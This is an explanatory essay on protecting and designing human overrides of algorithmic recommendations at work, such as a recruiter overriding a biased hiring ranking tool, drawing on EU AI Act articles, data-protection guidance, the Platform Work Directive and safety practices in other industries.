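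Time saved by software can become a target of this kind. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a tool for reviewing care requests that an internal committee at UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, approved in 2021. A doctor or nurse still had to verify that the main evidence was acceptable, but in tests the tool had cut the average review by six to ten minutes. Faster reviews are not necessarily worse, since software can find the relevant page of a long file. But once a company plans its staffing around the shorter time, a nurse who reads the whole file looks slow. The report warns that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp algorithms' recommendations, even if insurers use the technology only to approve requests.

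An appraisal can also treat the software's recommendations as the standard of good work. Suppose the logistics company rates its recruiters on "consistency" and measures this by how often they agree with the ranking. A recruiter who corrects 20 wrong scores then gets a lower rating than a colleague who approves all 300 recommendations unread. The company may see this as quality control, but it penalizes every override and so discourages correct overrides as much as mistaken ones.

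Employers increasingly have the means to count how often a worker overrides recommendations. According to the European Parliament, a computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of workers in the EU, and 35% of European companies use algorithmic management for evaluation. These figures don't show how many employers count overrides, but a system that logs who approved which recommendation already has the data to do so.

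Khan reports that an early version of another California bill, SB 1011, which covers critical infrastructure, would have banned performance metrics that may pressure workers into accepting an AI model's recommendations. A later version dropped the ban but kept workers' "unimpeded authority" to override the model.

A supervisor can also penalize a recruiter more personally, by questioning every override and no approvals, suggesting retraining, or giving the interesting vacancies to somebody else. Any of these could have an innocent explanation. The supervisor may want to know what the software missed, and a recruiter with poor judgment may need retraining. The difference depends on whether the supervisor examines approvals as closely and accepts a good reason for an override.

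Informal pressure is also hard to prove. UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court that naviHealth's personnel records do not include managers' notes, and that a personnel file may or may not contain informal reprimands. The Senate report, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*, refers to "informal pressure campaigns on employees" and says insurers are unlikely to have documented them. The report cites press coverage for these campaigns, so it does not independently confirm the former employees' accounts.

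A recruiter who suspects that overrides lowered their rating may therefore find no document that confirms it. The best evidence would probably come from comparing override rates with appraisal scores across the whole team, adjusting for how often each recruiter was right, but only the employer has the data to do this.

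## How an override procedure works in a workplace

An employer can remove much of what discourages reviewers from overriding an AI recommendation, starting with the screen they use and their daily caseload. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers can reduce risks only if they have the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A very dull job can take away that control because the reviewer's attention wanders, and fear of losing a bonus can distort the reviewer's intentions.

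Suppose the logistics company designs its procedure with this in mind and takes most of the steps from data protection authorities' guidance. A recruiter sees the former dispatcher's application, which the ranking tool has labelled "low fit".

### Reading the CV before seeing the score

At first the recruiter sees only the CV and the job description. They record a provisional view (interview, reject or unsure), and then the tool shows its score and the main reasons for it.

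Recording a view before seeing the score guards against anchoring, the tendency to hold on to whatever information comes first. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority's consultation draft of a guide for organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, describes this problem. If a screen introduces somebody as a "potential fraudster", the label will influence how the reviewer reads everything afterwards. The company can also measure automation bias by counting how often recruiters drop their own view once they see the score. The record also helps the recruiter if the new planner turns out badly, because it shows that the recruiter favoured the applicant on the strength of the CV before seeing the score.

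The step can fail in several ways. Recruiters in a hurry can click "unsure" every time to reach the score. Sterz and colleagues note that people accept a system less readily when it makes them think about the case first. Recruiters with poor judgment may also defend the opinion they wrote down, leading to more of the bad overrides that Angelova and colleagues found among bail judges. The company could limit these problems by hiding the score for only a random fifth of applications, which would still show how much the tool influences its recruiters.

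The AP warns that showing a risk score in red can suggest guilt, and that a bare figure such as 0.5 means little unless the reviewer knows what it is based on and how it compares with others. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, recommends displaying a confidence score beside each output and hiding sensitive data that the reviewer doesn't strictly need. In hiring, leaving out the reason for a gap in a CV protects the applicant's privacy, but it also prevents the recruiter from noticing if low scores go to women who took parental leave.

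### Ninety applications a day

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during reviews, but it doesn't specify the limit. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) thinks there is no ideal review time because it depends so much on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with the reviewers to see how long they need.

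Suppose such a trial shows that an ordinary application takes four minutes to review, and that one in ten raises a doubt that takes another ten minutes to resolve. The average is then five minutes, so a recruiter can review 90 applications in a working day of seven and a half hours. The 300 applications for the planner's job would take one recruiter more than three working days, so a company that wants a shortlist the same evening has to assign four recruiters.

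A maximum is useful only if it doesn't become a quota that everyone has to fill. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). They had the power to intervene and, in theory, understood enough to do so.

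The logistics company could also save time by reviewing fewer recommendations. Sterz and colleagues mention tools that identify obviously fair evaluations and leave the rest to a person. Nobody may then check the cases the tool lets through, which is especially risky if the software works poorly for a particular group. The company would probably do best to concentrate on rejections, because shortlisted applicants will meet a person at the interview anyway, while rejected applicants may never be considered again.

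### More choices than yes or no

The recruiter has read the score and still thinks the dispatcher deserves an interview. If the screen offered only "approve" and "reject", the recruiter would have to treat quite different problems the same way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists more options for air traffic controllers who receive suggestions from AI. A controller can accept a suggestion, adjust it, replace it with their own judgment, check with a pilot or supervisor, switch off a function for a while, or refer the problem to technical staff.

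Most of these options have an equivalent in recruitment. If the tool has misread "dispatch desk" as a clerical job, the recruiter can correct the entry and rerun the scoring. If the tool is unsuitable for one applicant, the recruiter can assess that person without it. Gaube and colleagues describe such a case, in which software evaluates transcripts of video interviews. A hiring manager ignores the evaluation because the transcript has too many errors, perhaps because of the applicant's accent. The manager needs to see the error rate to know this, so the software has to display it.

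Reviewers also need to know how the options work. In an example from the AP, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to correct the error.

The recruiter chooses "interview" and gives a reason: "six years' dispatch experience, score seems to reflect the gap". The company asks for a reason of the same length when a recruiter accepts a score. Sterz and colleagues suspect that some reviewers will leave a bad output alone if overriding it means filing a report and they have no good explanation ready. Requiring the same paperwork for both choices removes most of the extra effort of overriding (c in the earlier model).

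However, writing a reason for all 90 decisions in a day takes 45 minutes at 30 seconds each, and by the afternoon many reasons will read "agree with score". The company could instead ask for full reasons on a random tenth of decisions, and tell the recruiter which ones only after they have decided, so that nobody can avoid the form by accepting the AI's recommendation.

Requiring written reasons also favours the software, because a number looks more objective than experience. The AP gives the example of an assessor who concludes after an interview that an applicant lacks leadership, while an algorithm has given the same person a nine based on a cover letter. The assessor may be right but find the judgement harder to explain. A fair procedure has to accept reasons that cannot be quantified, such as "vague answers about managing a team".

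### Who has the last word

In this procedure, the recruiter's decision takes effect without a supervisor's approval, because the only consequence of a mistake is one unnecessary interview.

Scrutinising overrides but not acceptances can discourage staff from overriding, though many employers would be tempted to require sign-off only for overrides. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, according to the AP, and one adviser recalled a trainer's warning not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm, but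 fear can't be the whole explanation because they also had heavy workloads and little training.

Requiring sign-off doesn't always stop good overrides, as child-welfare staff in Allegheny County showed. But requiring it only for overrides, and not for accepting the AI's recommendation, slightly discourages every override.

For higher-stakes decisions, such as a dismissal, a second reviewer makes more sense than a supervisor. According to the EDPS, the second person can either check the first one's decision or decide separately, with neither knowing what the other thinks. Deciding separately avoids anchoring but always takes twice the work. In a hiring example with two designated overseers, Gaube and colleagues noticed that each might leave the responsibility to the other. The company therefore has to specify who checks what, and who decides if the two disagree.

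The EDPS's checklist also recommends a tie-breaker for cases where a person disagrees with a system's high-confidence output, with senior management involved where necessary. This is harder to defend as a general rule, because high-confidence outputs are sometimes wrong, and a recruiter who has to face senior management over these disagreements will probably learn to avoid them.

### The log and the safe fallback

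The company saves the recruiter's provisional view, the final decision, the reason and the time spent. It also needs to record the circumstances. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Thokozile Phiri asks whether an organisation could show, six months after a clinician's override, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system gave and which version of the model was running. Another participant, Royce Priem, points out that some facts can't be reconstructed later, such as whether the decision was still reversible. These are users' opinions, not the Commission's, but the practical point seems right. A recruiter accused of a careless override needs to show what was on the screen at the time, and the provider may have updated the tool since then.

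Logging overrides can also intimidate staff, as it did in Poland. Recording acceptances as fully as overrides would probably fix this. Air traffic control systems log everything controllers do, including what they say to pilots, so an override doesn't stand out. The company can also limit who reads the log. The people who maintain the tool need to know which scores recruiters rejected and why, but they don't need the recruiters' names.

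The dispatcher then receives an invitation, and the reason for the override goes to the people responsible for the tool. If the same fault keeps appearing, the recruiter escalates it.

The procedure also needs a safe default for when the tool stops or nobody reviews a recommendation in time. Letting the score take effect at the deadline is unsafe. Since a vacancy can wait a few days, it is safer to hold rejections while recruiters read the remaining CVs themselves in random order. Alphabetical order would give some people more scrutiny than others because of their name or where they live. Recruiters will hesitate to stop the tool if doing so means three days of extra reading for the whole team, so the company should plan for extra staff in advance. The EDPS suggests periodically testing how well reviewers decide without the system, since they need that skill when the tool stops.

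The EDPS's checklist comes close to a protected override right by calling for a formal mechanism that lets reviewers halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic fault, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". For single overrides, it calls only for the task description to mention that reviewers can override. The EDPS's 2025 paper goes further in principle, stating that reviewers can exercise their power only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding, but neither document gives them an enforceable claim.

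### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 100 of them, so there would be 100 errors without any review. Reviewer A overrides 60 of the wrong recommendations and 45 of the right ones. That leaves 40 errors and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 85. Reviewer B overrides 20 of the wrong recommendations and 85 of the right ones, which leaves 80 errors and adds 85, for a total of 165.

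Reviewers A and B each made 105 overrides, so they have the same override rate of 10.5%, even though A improved the results and B made them much worse. A high rate of agreement with a tool is similarly ambiguous. An external audit in Spain found that police officers followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. As the EDPS acknowledges, this could mean that the officers trusted the tool blindly or that the tool was good. The AP therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation.

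Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a better way to think about the problem. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how ready they are to report an error when they think they see one. A common measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of wrong recommendations overridden) − z(share of right recommendations overridden)

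where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Reviewer A overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, so d′ is about 1.9. For B the shares are 20% and 9.4%, and d′ is about 0.5. A person who guessed at random would score zero.

Suppose a frightened reviewer, C, recognises errors as well as A but overrides only when almost certain, and makes 33 right overrides and nine wrong ones. The last column of the table counts rejecting a good applicant as four times as harmful as holding an unnecessary interview, as in the earlier example about thresholds.

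| Reviewer | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| A | 60 | 45 | 85 | 205 |
| B | 20 | 85 | 165 | 405 |
| C | 33 | 9 | 76 | 277 |

C leaves fewer errors than A because, when nine out of ten recommendations are right, caution works better if all errors count the same. But C's caution saves the company 36 interviews while denying 27 good applicants their chance, so A is clearly better on the weighted measure. Protection from punishment might make C act more like A, but it would not help B.

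### Finding out which overrides were right

In practice, the company doesn't know which 100 recommendations are wrong. It has to estimate this with methods that each give only partial information.

The EDPS recommends analysing all overrides and also sampling the decision logs, for example 10% of them, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An experienced recruiter could reread these applications without knowing the score or the decision. This works fairly well for overrides, since 57% of A's were right and only 19% of B's. Missed errors are harder to find, because a tenth of A's 895 acceptances would contain only about four and a tenth of B's about eight, a difference that could easily be chance. The second reader will also make mistakes, so the company should treat the results as estimates.

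Seeded test cases, like the deliberately wrong scores in the anonymous exercise described earlier, avoid some of this uncertainty. Security staff who screen X-ray images work with a similar system called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the operator whether they caught or missed each one. The AP calls a similar check "mystery shopping". The logistics company could add invented applications with wrong scores to the queue, as long as it removes them before they affect the ranking of real applicants.

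It should also add some unusual applications with correct scores, because otherwise a recruiter who overrode everything would get a perfect result. Twenty planted errors are enough to tell A from B, since A would normally catch between eight and 16 and B between one and seven, but too few to rank A against a colleague who catches half.

An outcome audit compares decisions with later results, such as the new planners' performance. This is the most relevant evidence, but it arrives slowly and covers only the people the company hired. An employer that relied on outcomes alone would therefore discover A's mistaken overrides but overlook most of C's missed errors.

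Reversals on appeal have the opposite bias, because people complain about rejections and hardly ever about an undeserved interview. Many rejected applicants won't appeal, and a successful appeal may rest on information the reviewer never had. The AP still wants organisations to track complaints and objections. A cluster of reversals for the same type of applicant is a good reason to investigate the tool.

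If these checks show that reviewers keep overriding the software correctly, the software is probably at fault. The EDPS argues that a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

### Careless and biased reviewers

One objection to a ban on punishing overrides is that it would protect people like B, and it could also protect prejudiced reviewers. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. They also mention workers in badly designed jobs who override outputs just to feel needed. Employers can't be expected to ignore how their reviewers use this power, since there is good evidence that many overrides make decisions worse.

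The employer can refrain from punishing a single override made in good faith and still assess how well a reviewer decides over many cases. In B's case, it could point to the planted errors B missed and the overrides that turned out wrong when reread, offer training, and eventually move B to other work. It would have to judge acceptances by the same standard. A recruiter who approved all 1,000 rejections would leave 100 errors uncorrected, 15 more than A, and should also face questions.

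The AP advises that reviewers should not be punished for making a mistake, but that this does not mean incorrect decisions should have no consequences, and that the organisation should be able to assess the quality of reviewers' work. This advice is consistent only if "consequences" means something like feedback or training after one error, and more serious measures only after a pattern of errors.

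Prejudice needs different treatment, because an override based on an applicant's origin isn't made in good faith. If a recruiter writes in a message that they removed someone for being foreign, the employer can act on that one case. Usually there is no such message, so the employer has to compare overrides across groups of similar applicants, which again takes many cases.

The line is hardest to draw when there are few decisions to judge by. Even recruiter A, whose overrides are right 57% of the time, would get three or fewer right in about one of every 12 sets of ten. An employer that judged recruiters on ten overrides would regularly mistake bad luck for incompetence.

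Some single overrides are also too reckless to protect, such as a nurse dismissing a dosage warning without opening the patient's file. But an employer that dislikes overrides can call any of them reckless. A useful test is whether the employer would treat a colleague the same way for accepting a wrong dose recommended by the AI without opening the file.

The employer usually also decides what counts as a right answer. Langer and colleagues note that nobody can measure how well people detect unfairness without first choosing a standard of fairness. A recruiter who has to prevent discrimination and also find the best candidates may do well on one standard and badly on the other. If the company chooses agreement with the ranking as its standard, as in the "consistency" rating imagined earlier, every override counts against the recruiter in a competence review.

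The company can make this less likely by announcing its measures in advance, applying them to every recruiter, and having someone other than the recruiter's own manager reread the cases. Some cases will still be doubtful. Suppose B catches only four of 20 planted errors, and the company moves B to another job. The test results would normally justify the move. But if B had halted the ranking tool during a recruitment drive a week earlier, the results alone wouldn't show why the company moved B.

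## How a concern moves up and who must act on it

Adding the former dispatcher to the shortlist corrects only one score. If the ranking tool marks down everyone with a gap for parental leave, it will do so again for the next vacancy, and another recruiter may not notice. The recruiter who found the five women with low scores therefore has to get the concern to someone who can change the tool, stop its use or make its provider fix it.

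### From the recruiter to the authority

The table shows how this could work at the logistics company. The AI Act does not regulate how a concern moves up inside a company, so the deadlines for the supervisor and the system owner are suggestions. The law sets the duties of the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

| Who receives the concern | Trigger | Evidence | Answer due | Pending decisions |
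|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A doubt the recruiter cannot settle, or a second similar case | The CVs, the scores and the recruiter's reasons | Same working day | Hold rejections of similar applicants |
| System owner or review committee | A pattern, or no answer from the supervisor | All known cases, the tool's version and settings, a test | Two working days | Hold all rejections based on the tool |
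| Provider | Signs that the fault lies in the tool | Logs, test results, examples without names | Immediate investigation if the tool presents a risk | Suspend the tool if it may present a risk |
| Market surveillance authority | A possible risk or a serious incident | The same file, plus the steps taken so far | Measures within seven days of a serious incident report, otherwise no fixed date | Tool stays suspended, and the authority can order its withdrawal |

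The system owner is the manager responsible for the tool. A larger employer might use a committee that includes people from HR, IT and data protection.

Five cases are a good reason to look further, but they are weak proof because the recruiter went looking for them after noticing the first. The system owner can test the suspicion more directly by copying the five CVs, shifting the dates to remove the gap without changing the years of experience, and scoring the copies. If a score jumps from 48 to 71, the gap is almost certainly the reason. The recruiter may not be able to run this test, because it requires access to the tool outside a live vacancy.

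What should happen to a pending decision depends on who is harmed by waiting. An applicant whose rejection is on hold loses a few days at most. But when a care coordinator questions a predicted discharge date, the patient needs care to continue until somebody answers. Similarly, a benefits claimant needs payments to continue while a decision is disputed. A rule that freezes every disputed case would hurt both the patient and the claimant.

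### When the employer must suspend the system

Article 26(5) of the AI Act makes some of these steps legal duties. If a deployer has reason to consider that a high-risk system could present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.

The European Commission's *Article 79* page defines "risk", a term from EU product law, as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A tool that marks down women for taking parental leave probably presents such a risk, and the company needs only a reason to think so, not proof. The article sets no minimum number of victims.

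The reference to the instructions leaves a gap in the duty to suspend. If the low scores came from a setting the provider had advised against, the duty, read literally, would not apply. The company would still be breaching its separate duty to follow the instructions and would have to change the setting.

According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, once the provider knows of a risk, it must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authority. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

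The authority must evaluate the system if it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. If it finds a breach, it sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correcting it. That period starts only after the evaluation, which has no time limit. Article 26(5) also doesn't specify when the employer may switch the system back on. An employer that suspends the system promptly may therefore have to do without it for months, which gives employers a reason not to find a risk.

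### When a fault becomes a serious incident

Article 73 has firmer deadlines, but they apply only to serious incidents. These include deaths, other grave harm, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

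A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer should treat it as unreachable and take over its reporting duties. Spain's AESIA says in a non-binding guide that the report must go to the authority of every member state where the incident occurred.

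The recruiter's discovery may or may not qualify. The draft limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to significant interference on a large scale, and five women at one company are unlikely to meet that test. But one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender, and it doesn't specify how many people must be affected. The provider is better placed than the logistics company to judge the scale, because it may have sold the same tool to 200 employers. If the fault affected applicants in several countries, it could also count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days instead of 15. The five cases may therefore matter most as a reason for the provider to check for others among its customers.

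The draft also excludes incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use or errors by the system's users. If a provider used this exclusion to blame a recruiter who approved the shortlist, the argument would look weak. The draft counts harm as indirectly caused by the AI when a physician makes a wrong diagnosis after receiving an incorrect analysis, and a recruiter who relies on a wrong score is in much the same position.

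Prompt reporting also helps preserve evidence. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates and changed log files as things to watch for. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so a recruiter who saves up examples for an annual review may find the oldest records gone.

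Article 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. Article 26 will apply to recruitment tools 16 months later. The earlier date for Article 73 has little practical effect, because the exemption for older systems covers tools that reach the market before Article 26 applies. The final guidance was also still missing in July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

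### Duties the reviewer cannot enforce

All these duties fall on organisations. The recruiter's report can give the logistics company a reason to suspend the tool, but the company decides whether the reason is good enough. If the system owner calls the five low scores a coincidence, Article 26(5) does not entitle the recruiter to a second opinion, a written answer or a copy of anything sent to the provider.

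A written report can still change the company's legal position. If its own recruiter had sent the system owner five CVs and a test result, the company would struggle to argue later that it had no reason to suspect a risk. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the factors authorities must consider when setting a fine, including whether the breach was intentional or negligent and whether the company reported the breach itself. An unanswered email from a recruiter would count against the company on both factors.

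The recruiter can also complain directly to the authority. Article 85 gives this right to anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, but it only requires the authority to take the complaint "into account" in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The article doesn't require the authority to investigate or send the recruiter a reasoned reply. Complaints about most systems go through national channels, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains, and in July 2026 several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would receive them. Whistleblower law is the main protection for a reviewer who complains.

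### Stop cords and stop-work authority

Other industries have given workers more than a right to report. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord that lights up a board and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, then stops automatically if the leader has not dealt with the problem. The leader has to act to keep the line running, so the worker doesn't have to convince anyone that the problem is serious.

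Workers pull the cord so often that nobody stands out for doing it. In *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), a Harvard Business School case study of the company's Kentucky plant, Mishina reports that a worker pulled it nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of these pulls stopped the line.

The cord's own effect on quality is harder to measure. In 1984, Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed GM factory in California with many of its former workers, who could now stop the line. Shook, a former Toyota manager, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that absenteeism fell from 20% or more to about 2%, and that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best within a year. But training, teamwork and job security changed at the same time, so the cord's share of the improvement is unknown.

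The logistics company could copy the automatic stop. If a recruiter flags a suspected pattern and the supervisor has not answered by the end of the day, the tool would hold all similar rejections. This would work less smoothly than in a car plant, because a worker can see a badly fitted seat at once, while somebody has to compare several scores to notice a biased one.

Hazardous industries use stop-work authority, which allows any worker to halt a dangerous job. US safety rules for offshore oil and gas, as revised in 2013, require operators to grant it to everyone on a facility "without fear of reprisal". Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides the danger has passed, and the operator must document this decision. The AI Act gives reviewers no comparable power, and Article 26(5) has no such rule on resuming.

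Giving workers the authority to stop a job may not be enough. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, even though its owner, Transocean, had a policy that let any worker stop a job. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the US national commission on the disaster, describes a survey of Transocean crews shortly before the accident in which nearly half of those questioned thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey shows that many employees can doubt it is safe to stop work even when company policy allows it, though it doesn't prove that fear kept anyone silent on the day of the explosion.

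### Raising a concern twice

In hospitals, rank is the usual obstacle to raising a concern. TeamSTEPPS, a US government training programme for medical teams, teaches a "two-challenge rule" for when a colleague ignores a concern. A nurse who thinks a dose is wrong says so, then repeats it if the doctor does not respond. The doctor must acknowledge the concern. If the result is still unacceptable, the nurse goes to a supervisor or further up the chain of command.

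The rule makes repeating an objection less of a personal confrontation, because the nurse is following a procedure. It also covers cases where the doctor was busy and did not hear the objection the first time.

Evidence on whether training helps people speak up is mixed. *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith et al., 2009) found that trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more often in a simulated operation after learning the rule. But *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016), a randomised trial with 71 fully qualified anaesthetists, found that a workshop on speaking up made no detectable difference. Perhaps experienced doctors have firmer habits, or a better idea of how challenging a colleague could hurt them.

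The evidence on patient outcomes comes from programmes that cover more than the two-challenge rule. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet done so. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in the trained group and by 7% in the other. The training covered briefings and checklists as well as challenging colleagues, and the hospitals were not assigned at random, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the two-challenge rule.

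A recruiter could apply the same rule in writing by messaging the supervisor, messaging again the next day, and then forwarding both messages to the system owner. The procedure should require the recruiter to take the last step, so that a supervisor can hardly treat it as disloyal.

### Works councils and safety representatives

Worker representatives, such as a works council (the body that a company's employees elect to represent them), can raise a concern without revealing whose it is. If three recruiters separately tell the council that candidates get low scores after parental leave, it can report this to management as one pattern. It can also notice a pattern that no single recruiter has enough cases to see.

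A works council's powers depend on national law. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, employees can complain to the works council about how the company treats them. If the council considers the complaint justified and the employer disagrees, the council can call in a conciliation board, whose decision is binding unless the complaint concerns a legal claim. A recruiter could use this procedure to complain about an impossible caseload, but probably not about unfairness to applicants. But in companies with more than 20 employees entitled to vote, the employer must show the council all application documents before a hire, including those of rejected candidates. If the council suspected that the ranking tool treated parental leave unfairly, it could check these documents for mentions of leave.

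Safety representatives can go to the authorities more directly, but only about workers' health and safety. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work entitles them to ask the employer to take measures and to appeal to the responsible authority if they find the employer's response inadequate. Sweden's Work Environment Act also requires the employer to confirm a safety representative's request in writing at once and answer it without delay. If the employer does not, the representative can ask the Work Environment Authority to consider an order. If work puts a worker's life or health in immediate and serious danger and the employer does not remedy this at once, the representative can halt the work until the authority takes a position.

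These powers work much better against a scheduling system that gives warehouse staff too little rest than against a biased shortlist. They also require evidence that may not exist. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find out why. They object that the July amendment removed AI safety components in machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, and that the Commission has until August 2028 to add replacements to the machinery rules. Until then, the driver's report would not trigger Article 26(5), though the safety representative could still use the general safety law.

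### Where concerns get stuck

Many concerns probably go unanswered because a supervisor means to reply and never does. A deadline helps only if something happens when it passes. Under the Commission's draft, a provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider does not respond within 24 hours. The company can similarly send an unanswered concern to the next person automatically and keep the rejections on hold. An acknowledgement such as "thanks, we'll look into it" should not count as meeting the deadline.

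An answer to a concern can also bring no change. naviHealth introduced its length-of-stay target the year after staff complained internally that patients were losing cover too early. The system owner should therefore have to record the decision and the reasons for it, and tell the recruiter.

Escalation can also become a way to put off a decision, because a committee can always ask for more data and each request sounds reasonable. If the fault denies five good applicants an interview at every vacancy, and the company fills two vacancies a week, 60 people lose their chance while the tool keeps running during a six-week review. Suspending the tool during the review gives the managers who want it back a reason to finish.

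Reviewers can delay decisions too. Passing a difficult case to a supervisor is safer for a recruiter than overriding or approving the software's recommendation, because someone else takes the blame for a mistake. If four recruiters each pass on five cases a day, and each case takes the supervisor 15 minutes, the supervisor spends five hours a day on them and will soon start approving recommendations without reading them. The supervisor should return ordinary cases to the recruiter with advice, and reserve escalation for patterns and for doubts that the recruiter lacks the information or authority to settle.

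The hardest problem is a supervisor who is judged on the system's success. Suppose the head of recruitment chose the ranking tool, promised that it would halve the time to fill a vacancy, and has a bonus that depends on this. Every concern is then evidence against their own decision, and suspending the tool would cost them money. Even an honest manager in this position could find the five low scores unconvincing.

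The provider has a similar conflict of interest, because it must inform the authority if it admits that the tool presents a risk, but may not have to if it blames the customer's settings. The logistics company therefore needs a route that avoids both conflicts, such as a committee that recruiters and the works council can approach directly, led by someone with no stake in the tool. That person should also decide when the tool goes back into use.

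## The Platform Work Directive's protection for people who override

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives people who oversee the software of delivery, ride-hailing and other work platforms explicit protection that the AI Act lacks. Article 10(2) requires platforms to give them the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects them from dismissal "or its equivalent", discipline and other adverse treatment "where they exercise their functions".

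Suppose a food delivery platform's software flags couriers for suspected fraud and recommends suspending their accounts. A reviewer at the platform checks each case and rejects about a quarter of the recommendations. A manager who thinks fraud is costing too much then takes the reviewer off the team. Article 10(2) is meant to prevent this if the overrides were the reason for the removal, but how well it works depends on a few words in the text and on national law.

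### Who is "charged with" oversight

The protection applies to people whom the platform has charged with "the function of oversight and evaluation". Their seniority doesn't matter, but the task has to come from the platform. A customer service agent who reverses a suspension without being assigned that task would probably not qualify.

The directive covers systems, with or without AI, that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect the people who work through the platform, including decisions on recruitment, pay and access to assignments. A recruiter whom a platform has asked to oversee a tool that ranks would-be couriers is therefore protected, while the recruiter at the logistics company is not. If the logistics company launched an app that sent freelance drivers to collect parcels, it could have a protected and an unprotected reviewer in the same office. Wray (2026), in *The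 Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, argues that a service like this app counts as a platform even if it is a minor part of a larger company.

It is less clear whether two other groups are protected. Article 11 requires the contact person for couriers to have the necessary competence, training and authority too, but doesn't mention protection from adverse treatment. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. A platform could argue that this person isn't protected because they make the decisions and somebody else oversees them.

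The European Parliament (2022) proposed covering people "overseeing or reviewing" decisions, which would have removed much of this doubt. The final text mentions only oversight and evaluation. A court should probably look at what people do rather than their job titles. Someone who can reject the software's recommendation to suspend a courier is overseeing the software in any ordinary sense.

### Contractors and outsourced teams

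The words "or its equivalent" matter for reviewers who have no employment contract, since a platform can't dismiss a freelancer but can end their contract. The Council of the EU added these words in its June 2023 version. The preamble to that version distinguishes between dismissing employees and terminating the contracts of self-employed people, though only in discussing couriers and drivers. The phrase can reasonably be read the same way for reviewers. Refusing to renew a freelancer's contract because of their overrides would presumably count too, if not as an equivalent of dismissal then as other adverse treatment.

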